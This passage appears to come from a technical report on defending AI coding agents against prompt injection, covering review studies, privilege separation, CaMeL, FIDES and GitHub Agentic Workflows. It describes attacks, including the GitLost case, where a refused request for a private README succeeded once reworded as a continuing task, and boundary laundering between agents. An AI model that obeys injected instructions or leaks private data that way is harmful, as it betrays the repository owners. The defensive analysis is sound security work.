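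Reviewers also seem to pay less attention with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months, so a general drift toward leniency is unlikely to explain the rise.

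Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also commented less. The same pattern would appear if the agents had improved, since better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and the paper acknowledges that it had no measure of code quality. The finding is a reason to worry that a reviewer who has approved fifty good patches in a row has stopped reading, but it doesn't prove it.

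Riskier changes don't reliably get more attention. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, most of them by agents, and looked at those that change both the program and the files that build, test or deploy it. Such a change can alter the tests that are supposed to catch its own faults. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' changes of this kind were merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes.

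Among contributors without write access, the odds that a person reviewed the change were 63.7% lower for an agent than for a human. If a human's pull request had an even chance of review, an agent's would have had about a 27% chance. The study's two datasets give opposite results on whether agents' changes are more or less likely to be reviewed when they touch build files. The dataset in which review was less likely contains only about 120 such changes, and the larger dataset had lost almost all of its records for Claude Code.

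These three studies measure whether people looked, while *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether they caught anything. The study searched 4,022 agent pull requests for security weaknesses, using a model as judge and checking by hand. Automated and human review together had missed 81.1% of the genuine leaked credentials before the merge. People working alongside the agents had introduced 67.6% of those credentials, so the miss rate is evidence about review rather than about how careless the agents were.

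A plain-text credential is one of the easier things to find in a diff. If reviewers and tools miss four out of five of them, a disguised backdoor probably has a good chance of getting through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found a similar weakness in the review of agents' security patches. Reviewers merged many patches with familiar flaws and rejected others over minor issues.

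*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Santos, 2026) found that security-related agent pull requests took longer to review and were less likely to be merged than other agent pull requests. This suggests that people slow down when they can see that a change concerns security, so an attacker would avoid making a malicious change look security-related.

None of these studies planted a harmful change to see who would catch it, and few of the flaws they counted probably came from an attacker. Their figures are better evidence of how much checking happens than of how likely it is to stop an attack.

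### Scanners and model reviewers

Automatic scans avoid reviewer fatigue, but they detect only the kinds of flaw they were designed to find. On 18 June 2026 the data company Snowflake merged a change to a workflow in one of its public repositories. The change let anyone run commands inside the workflow by opening an issue. Wiz (2026), the security firm whose automated tool found the flaw five days later, reports that GitHub's security scan had analysed the final version of the change and raised no alert.

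Wiz first blamed Copilot for the flaw. GitHub replied that a person had written it and that Copilot Autofix, its tool for suggesting security fixes, had neither written nor reviewed the code. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* traces the mix-up to how GitHub combines the commits in a pull request. The combined commit keeps every co-author's name but doesn't record who wrote which line. Wiz now says it's unclear whether AI had any part in writing the change. The scanner's failure to catch the flaw matters more here than who wrote the code. GitHub says its scans have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but that doesn't show how many they missed.

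GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. It would catch some careless mistakes, but it is weaker than a second person against an attacker, because Copilot reads the pull request's title and description as well as its code, and a hijacked agent may have written all of them. GitHub recommends using Copilot's reviews to supplement human review, not to replace it.

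### The company's merges

The company's agent can push to the public library, so GitHub has to limit where it pushes. The company should set a rule on the main branch that blocks direct pushes and requires approval from a maintainer other than the one who started the task. It should test that rule with a harmless change, because if the agent has its own GitHub account, the ordinary rules may treat it as a separate author and accept approval from the maintainer who started the task.

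GitHub recommends requiring specific teams to approve any edit to the files that configure Copilot and its MCP servers. The company should apply the same stricter rule to its workflows, build scripts and agent instruction files.

Suppose a customer reports that the library misreads certain dates. The agent's patch corrects the date code, adds a test and changes a line in the build script. The reviewer should accept only the first two and ask for the third as a separate pull request with its own explanation, because fixing date handling shouldn't require changing the build. If the reviewer can't tell why the agent made the build change, the session log may show what the agent read beforehand. Copilot links each commit to its log, and a company using another agent should keep the logs itself.

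The reviewer should read the diff on GitHub and not run the branch on their laptop, where any hostile code would have access to their credentials. The library's tests can run in a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets, as workflows triggered by Dependabot do, so starting them by mistake does little damage. The workflow that publishes releases should run only from the main branch.

With a few patches a day, two or three maintainers can take turns reviewing. Yu and colleagues also recommend this, so that nobody builds up a long run of approvals. Copilot's approvals should stay off even for documentation, because later agent sessions will read those files.

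The hardest case is a subtle flaw in the date code itself, where the reviewer expects changes. No rule about files or branches would flag it, so the company depends on a reviewer who knows that code well and has time to work out what each new line does.

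## Separating the part that reads from the part that writes

The company can reduce its reviewers' workload if the model that reads strangers' bug reports cannot change the library. Security engineers call this privilege separation, which means dividing a system so that the part exposed to attackers lacks the authority to do harm. OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to remote servers, has worked this way since 2002. A process with almost no rights handles traffic from strangers, and a small privileged process grants only a short list of requests. An attacker who takes over the exposed process can still get only what is on that list from the privileged one.

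The privileged half of OpenSSH is ordinary software, so an attacker can't persuade it to grant a request that isn't on its list of allowed requests. When the privileged half is a language model, an attacker may be able to manipulate it through whatever the exposed half passes along, so the protection depends on what can pass between them.

### Keeping the raw text from the agent that acts

In the simplest arrangement, one model reads the issue and fills in a form, and a second agent fixes the bug from the form without seeing the issue. Suppose the form has three fields: the faulty function, chosen from the library's 200; the affected release, chosen from 40; and the type of failure, chosen from five. If an attacker hijacks the first model, it can send any of 200 × 40 × 5 = 40,000 forms, which is about 15 bits of information, and none of them contains an instruction. A 200-character free-text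 field would remove most of this protection, because a working instruction fits easily in that space.

A form limits what an attacker can say, but the report can still be false. If the company adds a field for the expected result, a hijacked reader can use it to report that the library should treat an expired date as valid. The fixing agent may then loosen a check that customers rely on. The patch reviewer has to check whether the change is right for the library, not just whether it matches the form.

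Willison proposed a stricter version in 2023, the Dual LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller stores the quarantined model's output under a label. The privileged model can use the label to have the controller show the output to the user, without seeing the output itself. The controller passes output to the privileged model only if software can check it, such as a choice from a fixed list.

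This pattern suits an email assistant, which can often move text around without understanding it. A bug-fixing agent has to understand the report. If it knows only that "report 1" exists, it can forward the report to a maintainer but can't repair the code. Willison warned that the pattern would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

### Six patterns and a coding agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six patterns, including the Dual LLM pattern. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so designers should build agents that can do less. All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its environment.

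| Pattern | How it works | A use for the company | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A maintainer asks for the open bugs, and software displays them | What the maintainer reads |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Read one issue, edit the date module, propose one patch | The content of the patch |
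| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Count how many issues report a crash | The answer about the attacker's own issue |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by label | Forward reports to the right maintainer | The text that the maintainer reads |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools | Extract the version number from every report | The values that the program handles |
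| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it | Turn a report into a code search, then drop the report | Which search runs |

Plan-then-execute gives the least protection for the company's main task, although it looks like the most natural fit. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't add a step to the plan, but can influence the code the agent writes, because writing code is already part of the plan.

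One of the paper's ten example agents is a software engineering agent that uses outside documentation. In the most secure design the paper proposes for it, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a formal description of the package's functions, and the coding model sees only that description. The description must follow strict formatting rules, such as a 30-character limit on names. An injected instruction would have to survive the conversion to reach the coding model. But the coding model also loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

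The design protects the coding model from what it reads, but not from what it runs. If the agent installs the package, the package's code runs on the agent's machine regardless of what is in the description, so the company still needs the disposable machine. Bug reports are also harder to convert than documentation, because a function's inputs and outputs have a standard form and a customer's account of an occasional crash doesn't.

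### GitHub Agentic Workflows, stage by stage

GitHub Agentic Workflows is the most fully documented product built on privilege separation. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that GitHub opened it to every repository on github.com on 28 October 2026. A run goes through these stages:

1. A compiler turns the developer's plain-English instructions and settings into an ordinary workflow. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects settings that would give the agent write permission.
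2. Software checks the role of whoever started the run and cleans the text of the issue.
3. The agent runs in its own container with read-only permissions. Separate containers hold the keys for the model provider and the MCP servers, and a firewall permits only listed domains.
4. When the agent wants to comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that checks the request's format and saves it to a file. Nothing reaches GitHub yet.
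5. After the agent finishes, software masks any of the workflow's secrets that appear in the saved files. A detection job then asks a model to look for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code.
6. If the detection job passes the requests, separate jobs carry them out, each with only the permissions for its kind of write. A job that posts comments can't change code.

The saved requests are staged writes, which are changes that the agent proposes and a separate component checks and applies. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the applying job to finish its checks before it contacts GitHub. The job rejects the whole batch if the agent has made too many requests of one kind. If the author has set a list of allowed sites, the job removes links to any others. It then checks the target repository against an exact list. Without that list, it can write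 only to the workflow's own repository.

GitHub separates guarantees that hold after an attacker has taken over the agent's container from those that depend on correct settings. Adding the checks that depend on a model gives this picture:

| Protection | What enforces it | If an attacker fully controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't write to GitHub | The permissions on its token | Holds, unless the workflow's author grants write access |
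| The agent can't copy the model and MCP keys | Separate containers | Holds, though hostile code can still send requests through the proxy that holds the model key |
| The agent can't reach unlisted sites | The firewall | Holds, but listed sites stay open |
| Only declared kinds of write happen, up to a set number | The applying job | Holds |
| Writes go only to permitted repositories | The applying job | Holds if the list is right |
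| Staged text contains no secrets | Exact matching and pattern scanning | Known secrets are caught, but encoded ones may pass |
| Staged text and code are harmless | The detection model | May fail |
| The agent reads only what the task needs | The reading token and the workflow's settings | The agent can read everything they allow |

A flaw in the firewall, the container software or the operating system's kernel could invalidate the rows marked "holds". Workflow authors can also bypass the protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover write permissions that a workflow grants directly or custom jobs that its author adds.

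Keeping secrets from a coding agent is also difficult because the agent needs compilers and other tools from the machine it runs on. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This lets builds work without installing every tool a second time, but it relies on GitHub covering every folder that might hold something sensitive.

The detection job is the weakest of these checks. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it uses the same AI engine by default as the agent it checks, so an attacker who can mislead one may be able to mislead the other. Workflow authors can also turn the job off. If detection fails to run properly, the workflow stops and applies nothing, according to the documentation, but this depends on a setting. The discussion under GitHub's *feat* (2026), a July 2026 pull request, describes one of GitHub's own workflows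 running detection in a mode that only warns. The engine produced no results, and the workflow still opened its pull request, with a notice requiring manual review. GitHub should choose the blocking mode.

The privileged side also has to handle files that the agent has written, which GitHub's specification lists as a threat. A component that holds a GitHub token looks for the repository's folder in a workspace that the agent can edit. A hijacked agent could plant a folder whose Git configuration names another repository or a program for Git to run, much like the GitSpawn attacks. GitHub's component therefore reads a single setting, without starting any other program, and checks the list of permitted repositories before it pushes. A planted folder can still make a permitted push send different content. GitHub accepts this in the specification because the agent controls the content anyway.

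### GitLost

Noma Security's GitLost attack of July 2026 is a useful test of this design because it leaked data through the staged-write system itself. Levi's issue included a request for a private repository's README among ordinary requests, and the workflow posted the answer in a public comment, the only kind of write it was allowed. Workflows with other triggers behaved the same way.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the request for private content when it was made on its own, but complied once Levi worded it as the continuation of an existing task. The private README was tiny, but source code could have leaked the same way.

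The settings that Levi published, together with GitHub's documentation from around that time, make it possible to separate the defaults from the choices:

| Setting | In Levi's workflow | Default or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the workflow's own repository | Read-only | Default |
| Permitted write | A comment | The author's choice |
| Token that can read other private repositories | Present | The author's choice |
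| Limit on which repositories the agent may read with that token | None shown | Default |

By default, GitHub's tools read only the workflow's own repository and public ones. The workflow's author must configure a token before the tools can read other private repositories, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agent may then use everything the token can reach unless the author also sets a limit.

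Developers commenting on the public test issue called GitLost a misconfiguration, pointing out that GitHub's documentation already advised workflow authors to grant access to as few repositories as possible. They are right about the cause, but a demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and a single organisation-wide token is a convenient way to give a workflow access to several repositories. The test doesn't show how many companies have done this.

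GitHub's author filter should have hidden an outsider's issue by default. Levi ran the test in Noma's own repositories, so the filter may have trusted the account that wrote the issue. The filter may also never have examined the text, because the issue that starts a run can go directly into the prompt after cleaning. A company that relies on the filter should test it with an issue from an outside account.

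The detection job runs by default whenever a workflow has staged writes. If it was on, it let the comment through. That wouldn't be surprising, because a reply that quotes a README contains no password or malicious code. The isolation worked, in that the agent had read-only access and the credentials stayed outside its container. Levi never tried to break out of that container, so the case doesn't show how well it would resist an attempt.

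### What GitHub changed

Levi had proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added it when the news broke. The product has changed more than the documentation. Before the disclosure, GitHub Next wrote that the system labelled data from private repositories but did not yet do anything to stop it from leaking.

On 12 July, six days after Levi published, GitHub merged a setting that lets authors opt out of two protections. One appears to confine the agent to public repositories, and the other restricts writes based on whether the destination is public. GitHub's specification for the gateway already defined both protections, so Levi's report may not have prompted them.

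By October, GitHub's specification listed leaks from private to public repositories as a separate threat, with protection on by default. Strict mode, which in July still accepted exemptions for individual tool servers, now refuses to compile any workflow that opts out. If the protections work as described, a workflow like Levi's should no longer leak by default. A company can test this by putting a harmless file in a private repository and asking its own workflow to quote it in public.

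GitHub now says on its product page that six layers prevent agents from leaking private data, and a diagram there shows the product removing every leg of the lethal trifecta. But the diagram defines private data as secrets and credentials, which excludes an unreleased product's source code and the README that Levi obtained.

### Why reading has to be limited too

Staged writes limit damage because software can check the type, destination and number of writes, which account for most of what makes them damaging. A leak can pass all of these checks. Levi's README leaked through a single comment of a permitted type, posted on the issue that the workflow was supposed to answer. A lower limit on comments wouldn't have helped because the leak needed only one.

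The applying job could not detect that some of the comment's text came from a private repository. Labelling data by origin is one way to address this, and GitHub's newer protections use a simple form of it.

Without labels, a company can follow a blunter rule and let an agent read only what everyone who can see any of its output is allowed to see. An agent that comments on a public repository should read only public material. An agent that posts only in the private repository can read the private product's code, as long as images and links in its output can't leak that code.

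SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* lists Noma's advice, including granting minimum permissions, restricting what agents can post publicly and cleaning user input. Cutting read permissions is the most dependable of these, because it works no matter how the attacker words the request.

### Summaries that gain trust

Many coding agents hand some of their reading to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that report back to the main agent. If a sub-agent reads a long issue thread and returns a paragraph, the main agent never sees the thread. The paragraph can still contain whatever an attacker wanted the main agent to believe, so this arrangement does not fully separate privileges.

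The summary may be even more dangerous than the thread. It comes from the main agent's own helper, without the stranger's name, and the rewriting has removed warning signs such as hidden text or a strange tone. A model trained to distrust instructions in a web page or an issue may not be as cautious with a helper's report.

GitHub's author filter could similarly let untrusted text through. GitHub Next describes a built-in list of trusted bots, including Copilot, whose content ranks as "approved", the same level as a maintainer's. Under these rules, if Copilot summarised a stranger's issue in a comment, a workflow that can't read the issue could still read the summary.

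GitHub handles this problem more carefully for stored files. A run that has read untrusted text could save false results in a shared store, and a later run with a higher trust level would act on them. The specification therefore gives each trust level its own branch of the store. A run can read what more trusted runs have saved, but not what less trusted runs have saved. An attacker who controls the machine might still tamper with the store directly.

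The main agent's software should give each summary the trust level of the least trusted text used to write it. If the main agent can push code and isn't allowed to read strangers' issues, it shouldn't read free-text summaries of them either. A form with fixed fields is safer because it leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions.

### Dividing the company's agent

For the date bug, the company could replace its single agent with a reader, a fixer and an applier, and leave the merge to a maintainer.

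| Part | What it reads | What it can do | Worst result if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, a model | One issue | Fill in a form with fixed fields; no tools or network | A false but well-formed report |
| Fixer, a coding agent on a fresh machine | The form, the public library and its packages | Run tests and produce a patch; no write access to GitHub | A backdoor in the proposed patch |
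| Applier, ordinary software | The form and the patch | Push to a new branch and open one draft pull request | Changes to any branch that GitHub's rules don't protect |
| Maintainer | The issue, the form and the patch | Merge | A backdoor in the library |

The fixer never sees the issue, but an attacker can still reach the fixer through the test output and package documentation it reads, so it gets no write access either.

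The applier should apply the patch to a clean copy of the library and never run Git in a folder that the fixer could edit. It should reject patches that touch workflows, build scripts or agent instruction files. It should write the pull request's description from a template, using the form's fields, so that a hijacked fixer can't publish prose. The patch could still carry data out, but the fixer has read nothing private to put in it.

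If the bug appears only inside the private product, the company can run a second fixer that reads the private repository and receives the same form. That fixer's applier can write only to the private repository. When the repair belongs in the public library, a maintainer rewrites it there by hand, which is slower but keeps private code out of the public patch.

GitHub Agentic Workflows covers much of this if the company keeps strict mode on, limits the agent to the current repository and permits one pull request and no comments. The reader would need its own workflow with a lower author filter, because the default filter hides most customers' reports. Passing the form to the fixer would probably take a custom job outside the standard protections, so the company has to review that code as carefully as the applier's. The company can first run everything in GitHub's preview mode, which simulates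 each write without making it.

Some reports, such as an intermittent crash with a long log, won't fit a form and still need a maintainer to vouch for them. The company could check how many of its last hundred issues the form can describe. If most need a person anyway, the reader adds little, and the company would do better to work on the applier and the limits on what the fixer can read.

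## Tracking where information came from

The company's applier can't determine whether a sentence in a proposed write came from the public library or the private product. *GitLost* exploited this gap. Information-flow control closes it by labelling each piece of data with who could have written it and who may read it. Ordinary software checks the labels before each action, so an attacker's wording can't affect the decision.

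### The labels and the rules

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adapts information-flow control, a theory from the 1970s, to agents. Each item carries two labels. Its integrity label, I, is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on who could have written the item. Its confidentiality label, R, is the set of people who may read it.

An agent usually reads many items before it acts, and nobody can reliably work out which of them influenced the model's next output. The context therefore takes the least trusted integrity label and keeps only the readers permitted for every item:

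- I(context) = I₁ ⊔ I₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Iₙ, where ⊔ means "take the less trusted of the two"
- R(context) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing unreleased sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex may read both emails, since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. So the agent can't reply to Marco without approval, even if its draft doesn't mention sales.

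Before each tool call, the software applies two rules:

- **Integrity rule.** A consequential action may run only if I(action) ⊔ I(argument₁) ⊔ … ⊔ I(argumentₖ) = trusted.
- **Audience rule.** Data may go out through a channel only if A ⊆ R(data), where A is everyone who can read the channel.

The table shows how the rules apply to the company's agent. A comment has to satisfy only the audience rule because, unlike a push, it isn't classified as consequential.

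| What the agent has read | Integrity | Permitted readers | Comment on a public issue | Push to the public library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's request | Trusted | Everyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| The request and a public issue | Untrusted | Everyone | Allowed | Blocked |
| The request and a private file | Trusted | Employees | Blocked | Blocked |
| The request, a public issue and a private file | Untrusted | Employees | Blocked | Blocked |

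The rules would have stopped both the GitHub MCP exploit and *GitLost*, because in each case the agent had read a private file and was writing to a public page. They also block the company's ordinary bug fix, in which the agent reads a public issue and pushes a patch.

Microsoft's own policy for this example is looser and blocks a public post only when the context is both untrusted and private. If everything the agent has read is trusted, no outsider could have prompted the disclosure, so Microsoft assumes that the user intended it. That assumption is reasonable for stopping attackers, but it doesn't protect against mistakes like those of the agents that published internal screenshots. A company with a public repository should apply the audience rule whether or not the context is trusted.

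Neither rule covers what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn a little about the private data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this. Preventing it would essentially mean forbidding any public action after any private read, even if the action's content is harmless.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) decides what the agent may do before the agent reads anything untrusted. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern's privileged and quarantined models. A task runs as follows:

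1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and it records which values each new value depends on.
3. When the program needs to understand untrusted text, it sends the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer comes back as another tagged value.
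4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and everything they depend on against a security policy.

Suppose the maintainer asks for a summary of the open issues in the company's private tracker. The program fetches the issues, has the quarantined model summarise them and posts the result. A hostile issue can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that reads a credentials file, because the program was complete before it fetched the issue. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't create a new one.

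Later work examines how strong this guarantee is. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL's tags as labels in a small formal language and proves that changing untrusted data can't change any value the system treats as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a purpose-built language, because Python's exceptions and loose typing make it difficult to verify a plan before running it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that each policy applies to one tool call, using the information available at that moment. A company therefore has no natural way to write a rule about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually delete every temporary branch it creates.

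The guarantee also fails when agents delegate to one another, as many coding agents do. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the entry as untrusted data, but then put the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hostile instruction and added the email to its plan.

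They call this boundary laundering, and they prove that under mild assumptions it is possible in any such hierarchy where some tool returns untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The instruction part can't depend on any tool's output. Everything else, with its labels attached, travels in variables that the receiving planner can't read.

### FIDES

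The same paper by Costa and colleagues introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop where the model chooses one action at a time. FIDES maintains a label for the context and tries to keep untrusted text out of the context.

When a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If an issue's number is trusted but its text isn't, the model sees the number and a variable name. It can pass that name to another tool, which receives the real text. This lets the agent copy the issue's text into the private tracker without the planning model reading it.

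If the task requires understanding the text, the model can question a separate model that has no tools, and the answer goes into a new variable. Alternatively, it can reveal a variable, which lowers the context's label and restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

FIDES can also include an answer's format in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. A policy can let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

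In practice, FIDES can choose its next step after seeing trusted results, whereas a CaMeL planner has to allow for every possible result in advance.

### Results on AgentDojo

Both systems were tested by their developers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Its 97 ordinary tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. None involves writing software.

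Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The success counts below exclude cases that they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly or that their policy permitted. The completion rates come from runs without attacks and are simple averages over the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES with its policy checks off | 21 | 61% |
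| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The labels stopped every attack but also blocked half of the ordinary agent's useful work. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered only some of that work. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

Two choices make the zeros less impressive than they look. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly, whereas a company has to guess where attackers will write. They also didn't count attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That is fair for an office assistant, where a distorted summary does limited harm, but the text a coding agent writes is the patch, and altering it can add a backdoor.

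CaMeL had similar results on the same benchmark. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, it was much more secure than filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. In their own 2026 tests, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

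The average combines very different results. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and large red-teaming exercises have found successful attacks against every leading model tested. AgentDojo can still show that CaMeL helps an older model, but it no longer usefully measures how much CaMeL helps the strongest ones.

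CaMeL's effect on task completion is easier to see on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent divides professional tasks among specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Successors from 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a planner that is given the labels and the policy and looks for a plan that satisfies both. An agent without the policy may reveal an untrusted variable unnecessarily and then need a person's approval for everything that follows. PRUDENTIA needed less human approval and completed more tasks than earlier systems that enforced the same policies. The tests used the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks, neither of which is about writing code.

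*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) is the work closest to software tasks. Its agents write programs in Scala, whose compiler checks how a program uses its data before the program runs. Each tool's definition lists the permissions the tool requires. If a program breaks a rule, the compiler rejects it, and the agent reads the error and tries again.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub projects, at least one model, MiniMax M2.5, solved slightly fewer problems under the compiler's rules (around 42%) than it did as an ordinary agent. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, all three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 points higher under the rules than with ordinary tool calls. A coding agent can apparently follow such rules with little loss in performance, but these comparisons didn't test whether the rules stop attacks. The compiler also checks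 only the program that the agent writes, so it can't control what the project's tests do when that program runs them.

### Why bug fixing is a poor fit

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks whose steps the agent can decide in advance from tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. An agent can plan in advance how to forward the latest three emails to a colleague, but if it should create a calendar event only when one of the emails asks for a meeting, it has to read them first. They classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as dependent on what the agent reads, most of them in the banking and Slack settings.

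Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. This is correct because an attacker could have written the file. A maintainer who tells an agent to fix issue 12 is also asking it to carry out instructions that an attacker could have written.

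Nearly every step of bug fixing depends on the previous one. The agent reads the date module, finds that it calls a parser in another file, opens that file, runs a test and reads the failure. A CaMeL planner would have to write all of this as branches before seeing any code. It would also need the format of each tool's output in advance, but error messages have no fixed format.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer, where plans are much larger. An average plan had 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, but 41 tool calls and 40 branches on the desktop tasks, because the planner had to allow for many possible screen states. Coding is similarly open-ended, though it may not need exactly as many calls and branches.

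Running the tests is a bigger problem because the tracker works at the level of tool calls. It records that the agent started the test suite, but not what the test code reads, writes or sends. To remain correct, Costa and colleagues' model has to give the tool's output the combined label of everything the tool could have read, and give the same label to everything the tool could have written.

On the maintainer's laptop, the tests could have read the private repository and the maintainer's login keys, so only the maintainer may see their output, and the agent can't quote a failing test in a public pull request. The tests could also have altered any file the maintainer can edit, so all those files become untrusted. If the test code opens its own network connection, the data never passes through a tool call that the tracker could refuse.

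### How quickly everything becomes untrusted

The integrity rule would stop the company's agent even if it had read no issues, because opening one source file from the public library makes its context untrusted. GitHub has defined labels for the results of its MCP server, and according to *Package ifc*, every file in a public repository is untrusted because anyone can get text into one through a pull request. Workflow logs are always untrusted because they can repeat text from packages or outsiders' branches.

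Confidentiality labels spread similarly. A search across several repositories returns a single label, so one private result makes the whole list private. GitHub's reasoning is sound, because once the results are in the agent's context, the model can copy any of them anywhere. But GitHub also labels the agent's own account profile as private, because the profile includes the number of private repositories. Under Microsoft's policy, an agent that read a public issue and then looked up its own username could no longer comment on that issue.

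Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges this for the version of FIDES the company released in May 2026, explaining that after an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the issue. Costa and colleagues mention a more forgiving method, which identifies the few items that influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those alone and labels it based on them. That would help an agent that happened to look up its username, but it wouldn't help with a patch, because the patch depends on both the issue and the source code.

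Because almost every session on the public library is untrusted, the integrity label hardly distinguishes one session from another. The confidentiality label is more useful to the company because it stays "everyone" while a session remains within the public repository and changes when the agent opens something private.

### Human endorsement

A person can raise an item's trust label after checking it. GitHub Agentic Workflows treats a merge as this kind of endorsement, which lets an agent do its work but also makes it trust a poisoned README that a reviewer missed. GitHub's MCP server labels the same merged file untrusted, which allows for reviewers' mistakes but leaves the agent with nothing trusted to read.

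Besides approval labels, GitHub now offers refusal labels, which lower an item's trust level to "none" and override any approval. A security team can keep the lists of blocked accounts and approval labels in one place for the whole organisation. But these lists don't apply to set-up steps that fetch GitHub content before the agent starts. Those steps follow only the general minimum trust level, so a blocked account's text may still reach them.

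Alternatively, the system can ask a person whenever an action would break a rule. This prompt can be more informative than an ordinary one because it can show where the untrusted data came from or who would gain access to the private data. But an agent whose context is always untrusted would prompt on every push, so people would soon approve the pushes out of habit.

A company could let a model do the endorsing, for instance by having an injection detector mark a document as trusted if it finds nothing. Costa and colleagues consider this possible but warn that it weakens the guarantee, since an attacker then only needs to fool the detector. *SafeFlow* (2026), a labelling system for groups of agents, doesn't allow a model to do the endorsing. Under its rules, a model's explanation can serve as evidence, but a label stays until a written rule confirms that the task needs the action and that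 the recipient is authorised.

### Fixed output types

The company's bug report form uses the same principle as the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. It works well for deciding which module to open or which maintainer to notify.

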